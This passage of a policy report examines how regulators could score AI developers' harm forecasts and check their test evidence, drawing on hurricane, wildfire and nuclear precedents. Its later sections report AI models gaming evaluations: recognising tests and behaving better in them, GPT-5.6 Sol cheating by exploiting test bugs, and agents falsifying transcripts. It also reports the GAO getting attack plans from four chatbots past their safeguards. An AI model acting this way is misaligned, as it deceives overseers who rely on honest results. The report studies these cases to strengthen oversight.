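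Records of past incidents can narrow some of these ranges, but they have large gaps. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses in 2024. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for worldwide damage, about 30 times as much, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The two figures cover different places and kinds of cost, and many victims never report their losses. Failed attacks are even harder to count, and a success rate can't be calculated without them.

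Jackson and colleagues add that incident records seldom show whether the attacker used AI. They also expect the baseline to become harder to observe, because once most attackers use AI for something, few attacks will show what criminals could do without it. A state that wants a baseline from real incidents should probably collect one soon.

The work by Anterola and colleagues shows how much the result depends on such inputs. They applied the formula to public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview and got $67.9 billion in additional harm a year, using inputs they describe as illustrative assumptions. If the worldwide total were $100 billion instead of $500 billion, the result would fall to about $14 billion. Their calculation also ignores any help the model gives defenders. Common attacks such as phishing account for about 73 per cent of the harm, and if defenders' use of AI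 cancelled all of that, about $18 billion would remain.

Anterola and colleagues therefore claim with confidence only that public access would add more than $1 billion a year. Even this claim assumes increases in the number of attacks and their success rates that nobody has measured. It is also about a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes, so it doesn't show that any single attack would reach the $1 billion threshold in the state laws.

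### Forecasting an AI-enabled epidemic

Biology has far fewer incidents to learn from, so forecasts depend even more on judgement. The largest study of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025). They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments (*superforecasters*), to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then asked how these estimates would change in 13 scenarios for what AI could do, and with various safeguards in place.

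| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

If the annual risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people rises from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, expected deaths rise by at least 1,200 a year. The superforecasters gave similar estimates.

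It is slightly odd that, in the second and third rows, the median estimate is lower for AI that lets half of all non-experts make a virus than for AI that gets a high score on a written test, since the first would seem much more alarming. The difference may be noise, or the experts may have taken the test score as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in other ways too. This makes the 1.5 per cent estimate hard to use. OpenAI's o3 had already reached the test score by April 2025, but it doesn't follow that the risk then rose fivefold.

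The last row assumes two things together: that developers keep their models' weights private and guard the models against jailbreaks, and that major economies require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. A single developer therefore can't attribute the whole reduction to its own filters.

In a follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues linked forecasts to Active Site's trial with 153 novices. They asked 77 forecasters for the probability of an outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent. After learning that AI had not significantly helped the novices, 65 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them, and the group's median fell to 0.2 per cent.

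The forecasters also estimated the risk for several hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent of the novices with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent did, and 1.3 per cent if half did. A tenfold rise in laboratory success therefore raised the estimated risk only about fourfold, presumably because an attacker would face other obstacles. A developer with a new trial result could use this relationship to make a rough forecast, but it would rely on the forecasters' assumptions about those obstacles.

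#### A calculation with its parts showing

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built the estimate from six inputs instead of asking for it directly. His model covers only individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. It starts with the number of people at different levels of training, then estimates how many could make a virus, how many could avoid being stopped, how many would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

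He compared the present with a future in which AI lets an extra 10 per cent of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack.

| | Baseline | With such an AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the technical work and avoid being stopped | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (range 0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (range 0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

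The ranges are 90 per cent intervals, and they overlap. The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because Righetti expects the newly capable people to be less likely to attempt an attack than trained virologists. He puts the share who would try in a given year at well under one in a million. If that share were ten times higher, the risk would be about ten times higher too.

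Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates of the risk. The median rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, close to Righetti's figures. Righetti co-wrote the epidemic study, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped to run his survey, so these results are not independent confirmation of that study.

### Why systemic harm resists the formula

The formula suits separate attacks whose sizes don't vary too much. It can also cover accidents if the number of attackers is replaced with the number of operators that rely on a model. But it gives only an average, which for systemic harm leaves out most of what a state needs to know.

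**Dependent failures** are one reason. In the earlier example of fifty water utilities, expected harm is the same whether the utilities fail separately or all at once. Attacks can also depend on one another. Anterola and colleagues note that ransomware attacks often start with stolen passwords, but their model treats the two crimes separately, so it leaves out the ransomware attacks that a safeguard would prevent by stopping password theft.

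**Heavy tails** are another. A distribution has a heavy tail when a few extreme events account for much of the total. In the worked example, one success in fifty causes more than $1 billion in damage, and these cases contribute at least $20 million of the $50 million average. With three successes a year, ten years of records would more likely than not contain no such case. An analyst using records without one would probably estimate the average at about $31 million or less.

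The human experts' estimates for ransomware had a long tail of large losses. These losses raised the average above at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a reviewer who looked only at typical outcomes would have missed much of the expected harm.

The formula also leaves out how **attackers and defenders respond** to each other. Suppose a new model raises the success rate from 1 to 3 per cent, which gives an expected six successes a year. The extra profit attracts more criminals, doubling the number of actors to 400. Companies then improve their defences and bring the success rate down to 1.5 per cent. The expected number of successes is still six a year, but only because the two reactions happened to cancel out. If companies took three years to respond, the expected number would be twelve a year in the meantime.

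An ordinary Bayesian network can't represent such a loop directly, because its links must never lead back to where they started. A developer can instead model one year at a time, using each year's results to set the next year's inputs. But the developer would then need to estimate how quickly each side reacts, and there is little evidence on that.

For systemic harm, a filing should give the chance of exceeding each of several levels of harm instead of a single average. It might estimate, for example, the chance that more than 10,000, 100,000 or a million people lose their water supply for over a day because of the model. If the developer can't estimate the chance for a million people, it should say so and describe the scenario anyway, because leaving it out would in effect treat its probability as zero.

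### Should a filing contain numbers at all?

The main objection is false precision. When a summary gives a figure such as $67.9 billion without its tenfold uncertainty, officials treat a guess as a measurement. A summary figure can also hide disagreement between forecasters. In the follow-up epidemic survey, a quarter of them initially put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference that is lost when only the median of 0.3 per cent is reported.

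Forecasts also depend on the question asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030. On average, they put the chance at 21.5 per cent if companies and governments add no further safeguards. That is far higher than the epidemic forecasts, but it covers more dangers and a longer period, and it is a mean, so a few very high answers could have raised it.

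Developers could also choose inputs that lower the estimated risk. Halving each of the three terms in the formula reduces the total by almost 90 per cent, and each change might look defensible by itself. Righetti notes that even without bad faith, analysts of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions from similar models.

Some of the people who build these models share the concern. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. Anterola and colleagues give a dollar figure for cyberattacks but no casualty figure for biological weapons, because they consider the evidence too thin. Righetti considers a number useful even for biological weapons, as long as it comes with its range and a qualitative discussion of the threat.

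His position is more convincing because a developer that calls a risk "low" without giving numbers is still guessing how many people will try and how often they will succeed, and readers can't see those guesses. Two reviewers could both accept "low" when one means a chance of one in 100 and the other one in 100,000. With numbers, they would discover the disagreement and could trace it to a particular input.

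Numerical estimates also help reviewers see which assumptions to check most closely. Suppose the developer in the worked example will not release its model if the marginal harm would exceed $500 million a year. With safeguards on, the harm would reach that limit if the success rate rose from 1.5 to 6 per cent, or if the number of groups rose from 200 to 800. Tests found a success rate of only 3 per cent even without safeguards, so a rate of 6 per cent is unlikely unless the tests were poor. Nobody has tested the estimate of the number of groups. A reviewer should therefore spend most of their time on that estimate, even if the developer's estimate of total harm is too uncertain to use as a pass mark.

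## How could a regulator judge such forecasts?

A regulator can usually judge a forecaster by comparing past forecasts with what happened. This works for rain and car accidents, but not for disasters so rare that a lifetime may pass without one. A state would have to score the parts of an AI developer's forecast that can be checked against results within months, and assess the remaining assumptions in other ways. Public bodies that review models of hurricanes, wildfires and nuclear accidents face a similar problem, and some of their methods would work for AI.

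### Why ordinary scoring fails

Forecasters have good *calibration* if the events they call 10 per cent likely happen about 10 per cent of the time, those they call 70 per cent likely about 70 per cent of the time, and so on. Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every day has perfect calibration, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

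The *Brier score* also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones:

**Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²**

A regulator could use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they believe. If a developer believes the chance of an event is 30 per cent and says so, it can expect a score of 0.21, but if it says 10 per cent it can expect 0.25.

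This method fails for rare disasters. Two of the forecasts for an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people were 0.3 per cent a year and 1.5 per cent a year. In a year without such an epidemic, the first scores 0.000009 and the second 0.000225, so both look excellent. A developer that put the risk at zero would get a perfect score that year, even if the true risk were 1.5 per cent.

Waiting longer doesn't help much. A year without an epidemic has a probability of 99.7 per cent under the lower forecast and 98.5 per cent under the higher one, so it favours the lower forecast by only about 1.012 to 1. These ratios multiply from year to year, so reaching 20 to 1 would take about 250 years without an epidemic. One epidemic would favour the higher forecast by 5 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent it.

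Even general tests of forecasting skill depend mostly on questions whose answers are known soon. Only a fraction of the questions on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, have answers so far, and these are mainly the ones with the shortest time horizons, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

### Forecasts a state can score

A state can instead score forecasts of *precursors*, events that can lead to a disaster but happen often enough to be counted. The developer would register its forecasts with the state before releasing the model, and the state would score them afterwards.

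| Precursor | What the developer forecasts | Who should measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | How many a test team will find in a fixed time | A team the state chooses |
| Incidents | Confirmed cases of serious misuse, or of agents breaking out of tests, in six months | An outside body with access to the developer's logs |
| Time to patch | Days until 90 per cent of users have installed the fix for a flaw the model found | Software makers and security firms |
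| The next model's abilities | Its scores on a fixed set of dangerous tasks | Outside testers |

Outsiders should do the measuring because a developer can reduce its count of incidents by looking less carefully. The state should also choose most of the questions, or developers will pick easy ones.

A forecast such as "we expect jailbreaks to be rare" can't be scored. A better one might read:

> Thirty days after release, a team chosen by the state will spend 300 hours attacking the public version of the model. We forecast a 50 per cent chance that the team will find no jailbreaks that work on at least eight of ten secret test requests, a 30 per cent chance that it will find one or two, a 15 per cent chance that it will find three to five, and a 5 per cent chance that it will find six or more.

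When a forecast covers several possible outcomes, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors. The developer scores 0.365 if the team finds no jailbreaks and 1.065 if it finds four, which is worse than the 0.75 it would have scored by giving each outcome a 25 per cent chance. The forecast specifies the date, the version, the testers' effort and the method of counting, so nobody can argue later about what it meant.

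A regulator can detect overconfidence by checking a set of forecasts, since a single miss could be bad luck. Suppose a developer gives ranges for 20 precursors and says it is 90 per cent sure of each. About two results should fall outside their ranges. If six do, the developer is probably overconfident, because a well-calibrated forecaster would miss six or more only about 1 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes independent results, but results for a single model are often related, so the state should combine results from several releases. It could then treat the developer's future "90 per cent" ranges as closer to 70 per cent ranges.

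Precursors can also improve estimates of the disaster itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes how analysts use a plant's risk model to judge how serious an actual fault was, such as a broken emergency pump. A state could do the same with the four-step cyberattack described earlier. An attacker using the unguarded model who has entered the network and installed malware has a 10 per cent chance of causing serious damage. Ten such break-ins in a year would imply one expected disaster, although there is a 35 per cent chance that all ten would fail. If the developer had forecast only two such break-ins, the state would know, without waiting for a disaster, that the forecast was too low.

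Forecasts about the last steps of an attack remain hard to score, especially in biology. A developer could forecast the share of novices who will complete the core tasks in the next laboratory trial, but not how many people will try to start an epidemic. If a developer has forecast such precursors well, a regulator has reason to trust its estimates of similar quantities, but only weak reason to trust its estimate of the final harm.

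If a high forecast would delay a release, a developer may prefer a poor Brier score to an honest forecast. Scores will influence developers only if a poor record makes the state more sceptical of their next filing.

### How to examine the other assumptions

*Sensitivity analysis* shows how much each assumption matters. The analyst changes one input at a time and recalculates the total. The simulation in the previous section used ranges for three inputs, whose middle values gave an expected harm of $150 million a year:

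| Input changed, with the others at their middle values | Range of expected harm per year |
|---|---|
| Number of groups that try (50 to 800) | $38 million to $600 million |
| Chance of success (0.5 to 4.5 per cent) | $50 million to $450 million |
| Damage per success ($10 million to $250 million) | $30 million to $750 million |

Capability tests mostly help estimate the chance of success, which has the smallest effect here. However, sensitivity analysis can't show that a range is right. A developer that gave an overconfidently narrow range, such as 190 to 210 groups, would make the number of attackers seem unimportant.

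A second estimate by independent experts can help show whether the developer's range is too narrow. The experts should make their estimate before seeing the developer's, because people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen. If they put the number of groups between 100 and 3,000, the developer would have to explain why its range is so narrow. The experts could be wrong too, so the state should examine why the estimates differ instead of averaging them.

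A state could also check forecasts by giving every developer the same scenario, with the same attackers and target, and asking each for the chance that an attack using its model would succeed. If two models perform similarly in tests but one developer answers 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10,000, at least one developer has probably made a mistake. Even if they agree, they could have made the same mistake, particularly if they consulted the same experts.

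### How well have people forecast AI?

A filing's risk estimates can go out of date quickly, so a reviewer needs to know how well people predict AI progress. Their record is mixed, and some of their worst errors concern the abilities most relevant to these filings.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts collected from 169 people in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers, and subject experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. But both groups had underestimated AI progress on three tests, in mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts. The experts had given probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent to the results that AI models achieved, and the superforecasters had underestimated progress even more.

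An event with a probability of 21 per cent should happen about one time in five, so one such surprise doesn't show bad forecasting. The chance of all three results would be only about 2 per cent if they were independent, but the same general progress in AI improved all three scores. The three surprises are therefore closer to one large error about the speed of progress than to three separate ones.

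In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cited this record alongside new forecasts. The median forecasts for a very hard programming test were low, but a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60 per cent by 2030.

Most experts in the epidemic study didn't expect AI to match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but it did in early 2025.

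Forecasts made only a year ahead have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two AI tests and fairly close on two more. But forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, by 20 percentage points. Epoch AI suggests they didn't extend the existing trend and assumed the challenges would be hard for AI. The UK's AISI made a similar mistake about its Zero Energy range, although it had its own test results to work from.

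People sometimes overestimate AI's effects. In the trial with 153 novices, far fewer of the AI group completed the core laboratory tasks than the researchers had expected. Forecasters seem more likely to underestimate AI's scores on computer tests than how much it helps people in practice, though one trial is weak evidence about practical help.

A developer that assumes slow progress in cyber capability should therefore have to justify that assumption. Suppose a model completes 40 per cent of a set of attacks, and its developer expects the best model available in a year to complete 50 per cent. An error as large as the one on Cybench would make the true figure 70 per cent. If the developer's safety argument holds only up to 60 per cent, it could fail well before the year is over. The developer should state that limit in the filing and give the date when the recent trend would reach it, and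 an earlier date in case progress speeds up.

States should also ask developers the same questions with every filing. Reviewers could then see whether a developer kept revising its forecasts in the same direction, which would suggest that it was learning too slowly from its errors. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) repeats a question that the institute first put to its panel in 2025.

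### Florida's hurricane models

Florida reviews models of rare disasters. Its legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995 because insurers had begun to set prices with computer models. These models simulate many hurricanes and estimate the damage to insured homes. To justify a price to the state, an insurer must use a model or method that the commission has found accurate or reliable, without adjusting it.

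The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) contains standards for a hurricane model's meteorology, statistics, treatment of buildings, insurance calculations and software, and for the qualifications of the people who built it. The commission revises these standards every two years. The modelling company must submit evidence that it meets each one, including results for storms and buildings that the commission specifies. Every company has to answer the same questions, so reviewers can compare the models.

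A team of outside experts then visits the company and supervises a run of the model. Otherwise, the company could adjust the model to produce the results the reviewers want. An AI developer could similarly skew its forecast by choosing a favourable harness or set of tasks, so a state should be able to change the forecast's inputs and watch the developer run it again.

The visits are short but demanding. The commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025) describes a four-day review of a model from the company Impact Forecasting. Its *Professional Team Report* (2021) shows that the same company needed two further checks after a five-day remote review. The commission later accepted the model.

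Florida also protects trade secrets. The experts examine confidential material at the company and delete their copies and digital notes before they leave. The commission can discuss the material in a closed meeting, but it must vote in public. A company that fails the review can appeal with new information. Hurricane modellers have accepted this outside review for decades, so AI developers would struggle to argue that confidentiality makes it impossible.

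The commission calls a model "accurate" if it meets the standards, and "reliable" if repeated runs give statistically similar results without known bias. It doesn't claim that an approved model's forecasts will match what happens. A state that reviewed AI forecasts should be equally clear about what its approval means, because a company could otherwise advertise a review of its methods as proof that its AI model is safe.

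Staffing is a weakness. The law reserves most of the twelve seats for people with particular expertise or jobs, but in November 2025 five seats were vacant, including those for experts in statistics, meteorology and computer system design. The state's chief financial officer makes the appointments to all five seats. The outside team still had specialists in these fields, but the voting members had lost much of the knowledge the legislature wanted them to have. An AI commission would face the same danger and would also have to compete with AI companies for staff.

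Florida's data give it another advantage. *Fla. Stat. 627.06281* requires home insurers to hand over loss data within 30 days of a written request, so that researchers at a public university can maintain a public hurricane model. This gives the state a second estimate that no private modelling company controls. After a hurricane, insurers use the Florida Office of Insurance Regulation's *Catastrophe Reporting Form* (2026) to report their claims and which version of the model they used for their financial projections, so the state can compare projected losses with actual ones.

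### California's wildfire models

California took a lighter approach when it began letting home insurers use wildfire models to set prices. Under rules adopted in December 2024, a state official called the Model Advisor reviews a model before insurers rely on it. The first review began on February 20, 2025, according to the California Department of Insurance. The advisor published a checklist, examined the model and decided what information about the model insurers must make public when they ask to change their prices. That decision lasts four years unless the model changes substantially.

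The California Department of Insurance (2025) describes the process as a thorough six-month review of the models' integrity, open to public participation. The modelling company Verisk says consumer advocates took part. The department had finished reviewing three companies' models by the end of the first round.

California's reviews have a narrower formal purpose than Florida's, because officials decide what information the public must receive. This makes California's system easier to adapt to the present AI laws, which also rely on disclosure. The state could publish a checklist of the assumptions, ranges and precursor forecasts that every developer must include, without certifying that any forecast is correct. But a four-year term would be far too long for AI.

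### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear regulators have had to judge forecasts with almost no disasters to learn from. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, published the Reactor Safety Study. The study used fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability and consequences of a reactor accident. In its press release, the NRC said a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance of dying in such an accident each year.

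After a congressman questioned the study, the NRC appointed seven reviewers, including critics and supporters. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that its error ranges were in general "greatly understated".

They gave several reasons. The analysts had too little data for many parts of the calculation and no good way to estimate failures with a common cause, such as an earthquake that damages several safety systems at once. In one case they had two estimates that differed by a factor of a million and used the *geometric mean*, the square root of their product. If the higher estimate was right, the result was a thousand times too low. A regulator should be suspicious when an AI developer combines such different estimates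 into one number.

Commercial reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years without a core melt, so experience could give only an upper limit on the probability of one. By a standard calculation, 300 reactor-years without a core melt are compatible with a risk as high as about 1 per cent per reactor per year.

Lewis and colleagues also called the study "inscrutable" because readers couldn't follow a calculation from beginning to end. This made outside review difficult, and the analysts evaded some valid criticisms. The executive summary, which most policymakers read instead of the full report, understated the uncertainty and the possible consequences. The current AI laws have a similar weakness, since developers publish only summaries of their risk assessments.

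Supporters of the study defended its risk estimate more strongly than its error ranges. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply that drew on work for the electricity industry, argued that the study's estimate of average risk was probably 12 times too high, but also found its error ranges too small by a factor of 13. A later paper, *WASH-1400* (1981), reported that the ranges were perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily by much.

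The NRC kept the method. In January 1979 its chairman sent Congress a new policy (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Staff could still use the study to compare designs or kinds of accident, but not as the main basis for a decision.

This distinction was sensible because a comparison of risks can be right even when the estimated total is badly wrong. The study had found that small leaks and human error contributed substantially to the risk, and the reviewers complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. In March 1979, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. An AI regulator might likewise reject a developer's figure for total harm but use the analysis behind it to decide which safeguard to test first.

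The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also changed how it reviewed such work. When its researchers published a draft successor to the study in 1989, the commission asked for a peer review because it intended to base policy on the results.

### Why AI is harder

A review body for AI forecasts could be about the size of Florida's hurricane model commission, which has accepted models from six organisations under its 2023 standards, since only a handful of companies currently make frontier models. Published standards, supervised tests and common scenarios would transfer fairly easily. Florida's timetable would be harder to transfer, because a review can take up to nine months from the company's notice to the final vote, and OpenAI went from its first High cyber model to its first Critical one in about seven months. A state would therefore need to approve a developer's forecasting method in advance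 and then check only the new inputs before each release.

The lack of loss data is a larger problem. Florida can compare a hurricane model with insurance claims from real hurricanes, but no state has a comparable record of losses from AI misuse. A state could require developers and insurers to report such losses in a common format, but a useful record would take years to build. Until then, a reviewer can check whether a developer's reasoning is sound and its precursor forecasts are accurate, but not whether its estimate of total losses is roughly correct.

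Unlike hurricanes, adversaries also adapt. A Florida report on weak roofs in one county would not change where hurricanes land, but if a developer publishes the weaknesses of its filter, attackers will use them. They may also switch to a new method after the developer blocks an old one, so accurate forecasts of last year's attacks may not mean that this year's forecasts are accurate.

A forecast can turn out wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a developer predicts 20 serious incidents, the state demands a better filter, and only three occur. Scoring the forecast only against the number of incidents would penalize the developer for a useful warning. The developer should make two forecasts, one with the existing safeguards and one with the stronger ones, and the state should score the one that matches the safeguards actually used.

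The Reactor Safety Study left out sabotage. Lewis and colleagues agreed with that decision because nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence, though they considered it important. The NRC dealt with sabotage through stricter security standards. An AI regulator can't leave out deliberate attacks, since they account for most of the cyber and biological risk, but it can consider how many people will attack separately from what happens when they do.

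The state could, for example, specify an attacker with $100,000, three months and a university degree in computing, and ask the developer to estimate the chance that its safeguards would stop them. Outside teams with the same resources could then test that forecast. The number of such attackers would still be a matter of judgement. The developer should give it as a wide range, and the state should compare that range with its own experts' estimate.

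## How could a regulator check the evidence behind a filing?

A developer's forecasts are only as reliable as the test results behind them, and the developer usually runs the tests itself. A regulator can check those results without redoing all the work if the developer records how it tested the model as well as the model's scores. Whoever does the checking also needs skill, access and independence, and state law has only begun to provide for that.

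### How can an accurate test result mislead?

**Weak elicitation** makes a model look less capable than it is. A regulator can spot it more easily from scores at several levels of effort than from a single score. Suppose a model completes 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks with one hour for each, 35 per cent with four hours and 50 per cent with sixteen. The score is still rising, so an attacker who gave the model a week would probably do better than 50 per cent. If the scores were 20, 24 and 25 per cent, more time would probably add little. The developer should report how the score changed as testers gave the model more time, more attempts and better tools, and explain why the testers stopped where they did.

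**Too little time or access** is mostly a problem for outside testers. METR (2026) reports that when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning, a guide to setting up the harness, and answers to some of its questions. A team that had only the public version for two days could truthfully report that it found nothing dangerous, so the developer should disclose which version the outsiders tested, for how many hours, and anything they asked for and didn't get. It should also give the number of attempts, because a model that fails all 30 attempts at an attack could still have a true success rate as high as about 10 per cent.

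**Test questions that appear in the training data** raise a model's score. In a test of dangerous abilities, this exaggerates the danger, but it can also hide progress from one model to the next. Suppose an older model was trained on half the questions and scored 70 per cent, while a new model trained on none of them also scores 70 per cent. The developer would report no improvement, although the new model is much more capable. The error is more directly dangerous in a test of safeguards, where a model trained to refuse the exact requests in the test looks safer than it is. A developer should say whether it searched the training data for the test questions, what it found, and how the model scored on questions written after the training data's cutoff date.

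**Models that recognise a test** may behave better in it than they would in ordinary use. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of test awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in one experimental training run. A single run can't show how common test awareness is in released models, but METR also observed substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model can look safer because it recognises more of its tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of tests when it shows no sign of recognising them and in 1 per cent when it does. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, it misbehaves in 8.2 per cent overall. If a later version recognises nine-tenths, the rate falls to 1.9 per cent, even though the model would behave no better outside a test. The developer should report the share of runs with signs of awareness and give the results for those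 runs separately. The comparison will be imperfect because a model may recognise the least realistic tests most easily and may recognise others without showing any sign.

### When the model cheats

A model can also score well by breaking the rules of the test. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of harness.

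METR was trying to measure the model's *50% time horizon*. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that a model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can run. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
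|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The lowest figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the middle estimate has a very wide interval. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

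No rule for scoring cheating would have solved the problem. If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underrate a model that could have completed the task honestly, but if it counts cheating as success, it may overrate a model whose shortcut exists only in the test. In a cybersecurity analysis, skill at finding and exploiting bugs in the test software is also relevant evidence.

METR still judged that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. That judgement was reasonable, but it depends partly on the developer's own figures and on an assumption that the new model follows the trend.

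A developer that filed only the 11.3-hour figure would be reporting a real result obtained by a standard method, and a reviewer would have no reason to doubt it. The developer should instead report how many runs had detected cheating, how it was detected, and the score under each of the three rules. Reviewers should also see the exact instructions the model received, since METR believes the wording can affect how often a model cheats.

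METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed the model's misconduct and told METR about it, which suggests that the company would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A regulator therefore can't treat a drop in reported incidents as proof of improvement. METR adds that ordinary testing before release can't settle the question, which requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

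### Five ways to check

| Form of checking | Access the reviewer needs | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the filing | The unredacted text | Missing threat models; conclusions that don't follow from the results | Anything the developer left out |
| Examining raw logs | Complete transcripts, scoring rules and a list of every test run | Cheating, signs of test awareness, scoring errors, unreported runs | Abilities the tests never drew out |
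| Repeating selected tests | The exact model with and without safeguards, the harness and the tasks | Results that nobody else can reproduce | Flaws in the design of the test |
| Commissioning new tests | The same model access; an ordinary account may be enough for testing safeguards | Weaknesses the developer didn't look for | Events inside the company |
| Placing evaluators inside the developer | Training and monitoring systems, internal records and staff | Problems during training and internal use; differences between the filing and actual practice | Whatever the access agreement rules out |

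A small agency could read every filing closely, since this requires expertise but no access to the model. The reviewer would check that each conclusion follows from the results and that the developer has made the disclosures described above.

The next easiest check is to read transcripts of the model's runs. The reviewer, not the developer, should choose them at random. If a model cheated in 2 per cent of its runs, a random sample of 150 transcripts would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case. The reviewer should also compare the transcripts with records the model couldn't alter, because the agents in the Hugging Face breach falsified some of their transcripts.

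The list of test runs matters because a developer can choose which runs to report. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts at an attack. A developer that runs five sets of ten attempts and files only the lowest result would report a success rate of about 14 per cent on average, even though every transcript in the filing would be accurate.

Repeating a test takes more resources, so a reviewer should choose tests that would overturn the developer's conclusion if their results didn't hold up, especially those with results close to a threshold. If a second team gets a much higher score, the developer's test probably didn't bring out the model's full capabilities. If the team gets the same score with the same harness and time limit, it has confirmed the result but may have repeated the developer's mistakes.

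#### A government test of four chatbots

New tests avoid that problem. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Investigators randomly assigned two products to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards were triggered on all four, leading to refused requests or suspended accounts, for instance. Investigators still got usable information from each product in less than 12 hours, and judged the resulting plans largely viable.

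A state could copy this approach without a developer's cooperation, though only for a product that is already available, and it should improve on the method. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't support comparisons between products. The investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI asked where details in the plans had come from. A comparison group working without AI would help answer that question. Without that comparison, such tests can show that safeguards fail but not how much the product adds.

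#### Evaluators inside the company

OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors are an early attempt at the most thorough form of checking. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors can see versions of a model saved during training, source code, training and test data, and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They can also talk to the staff responsible. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish its discoveries.

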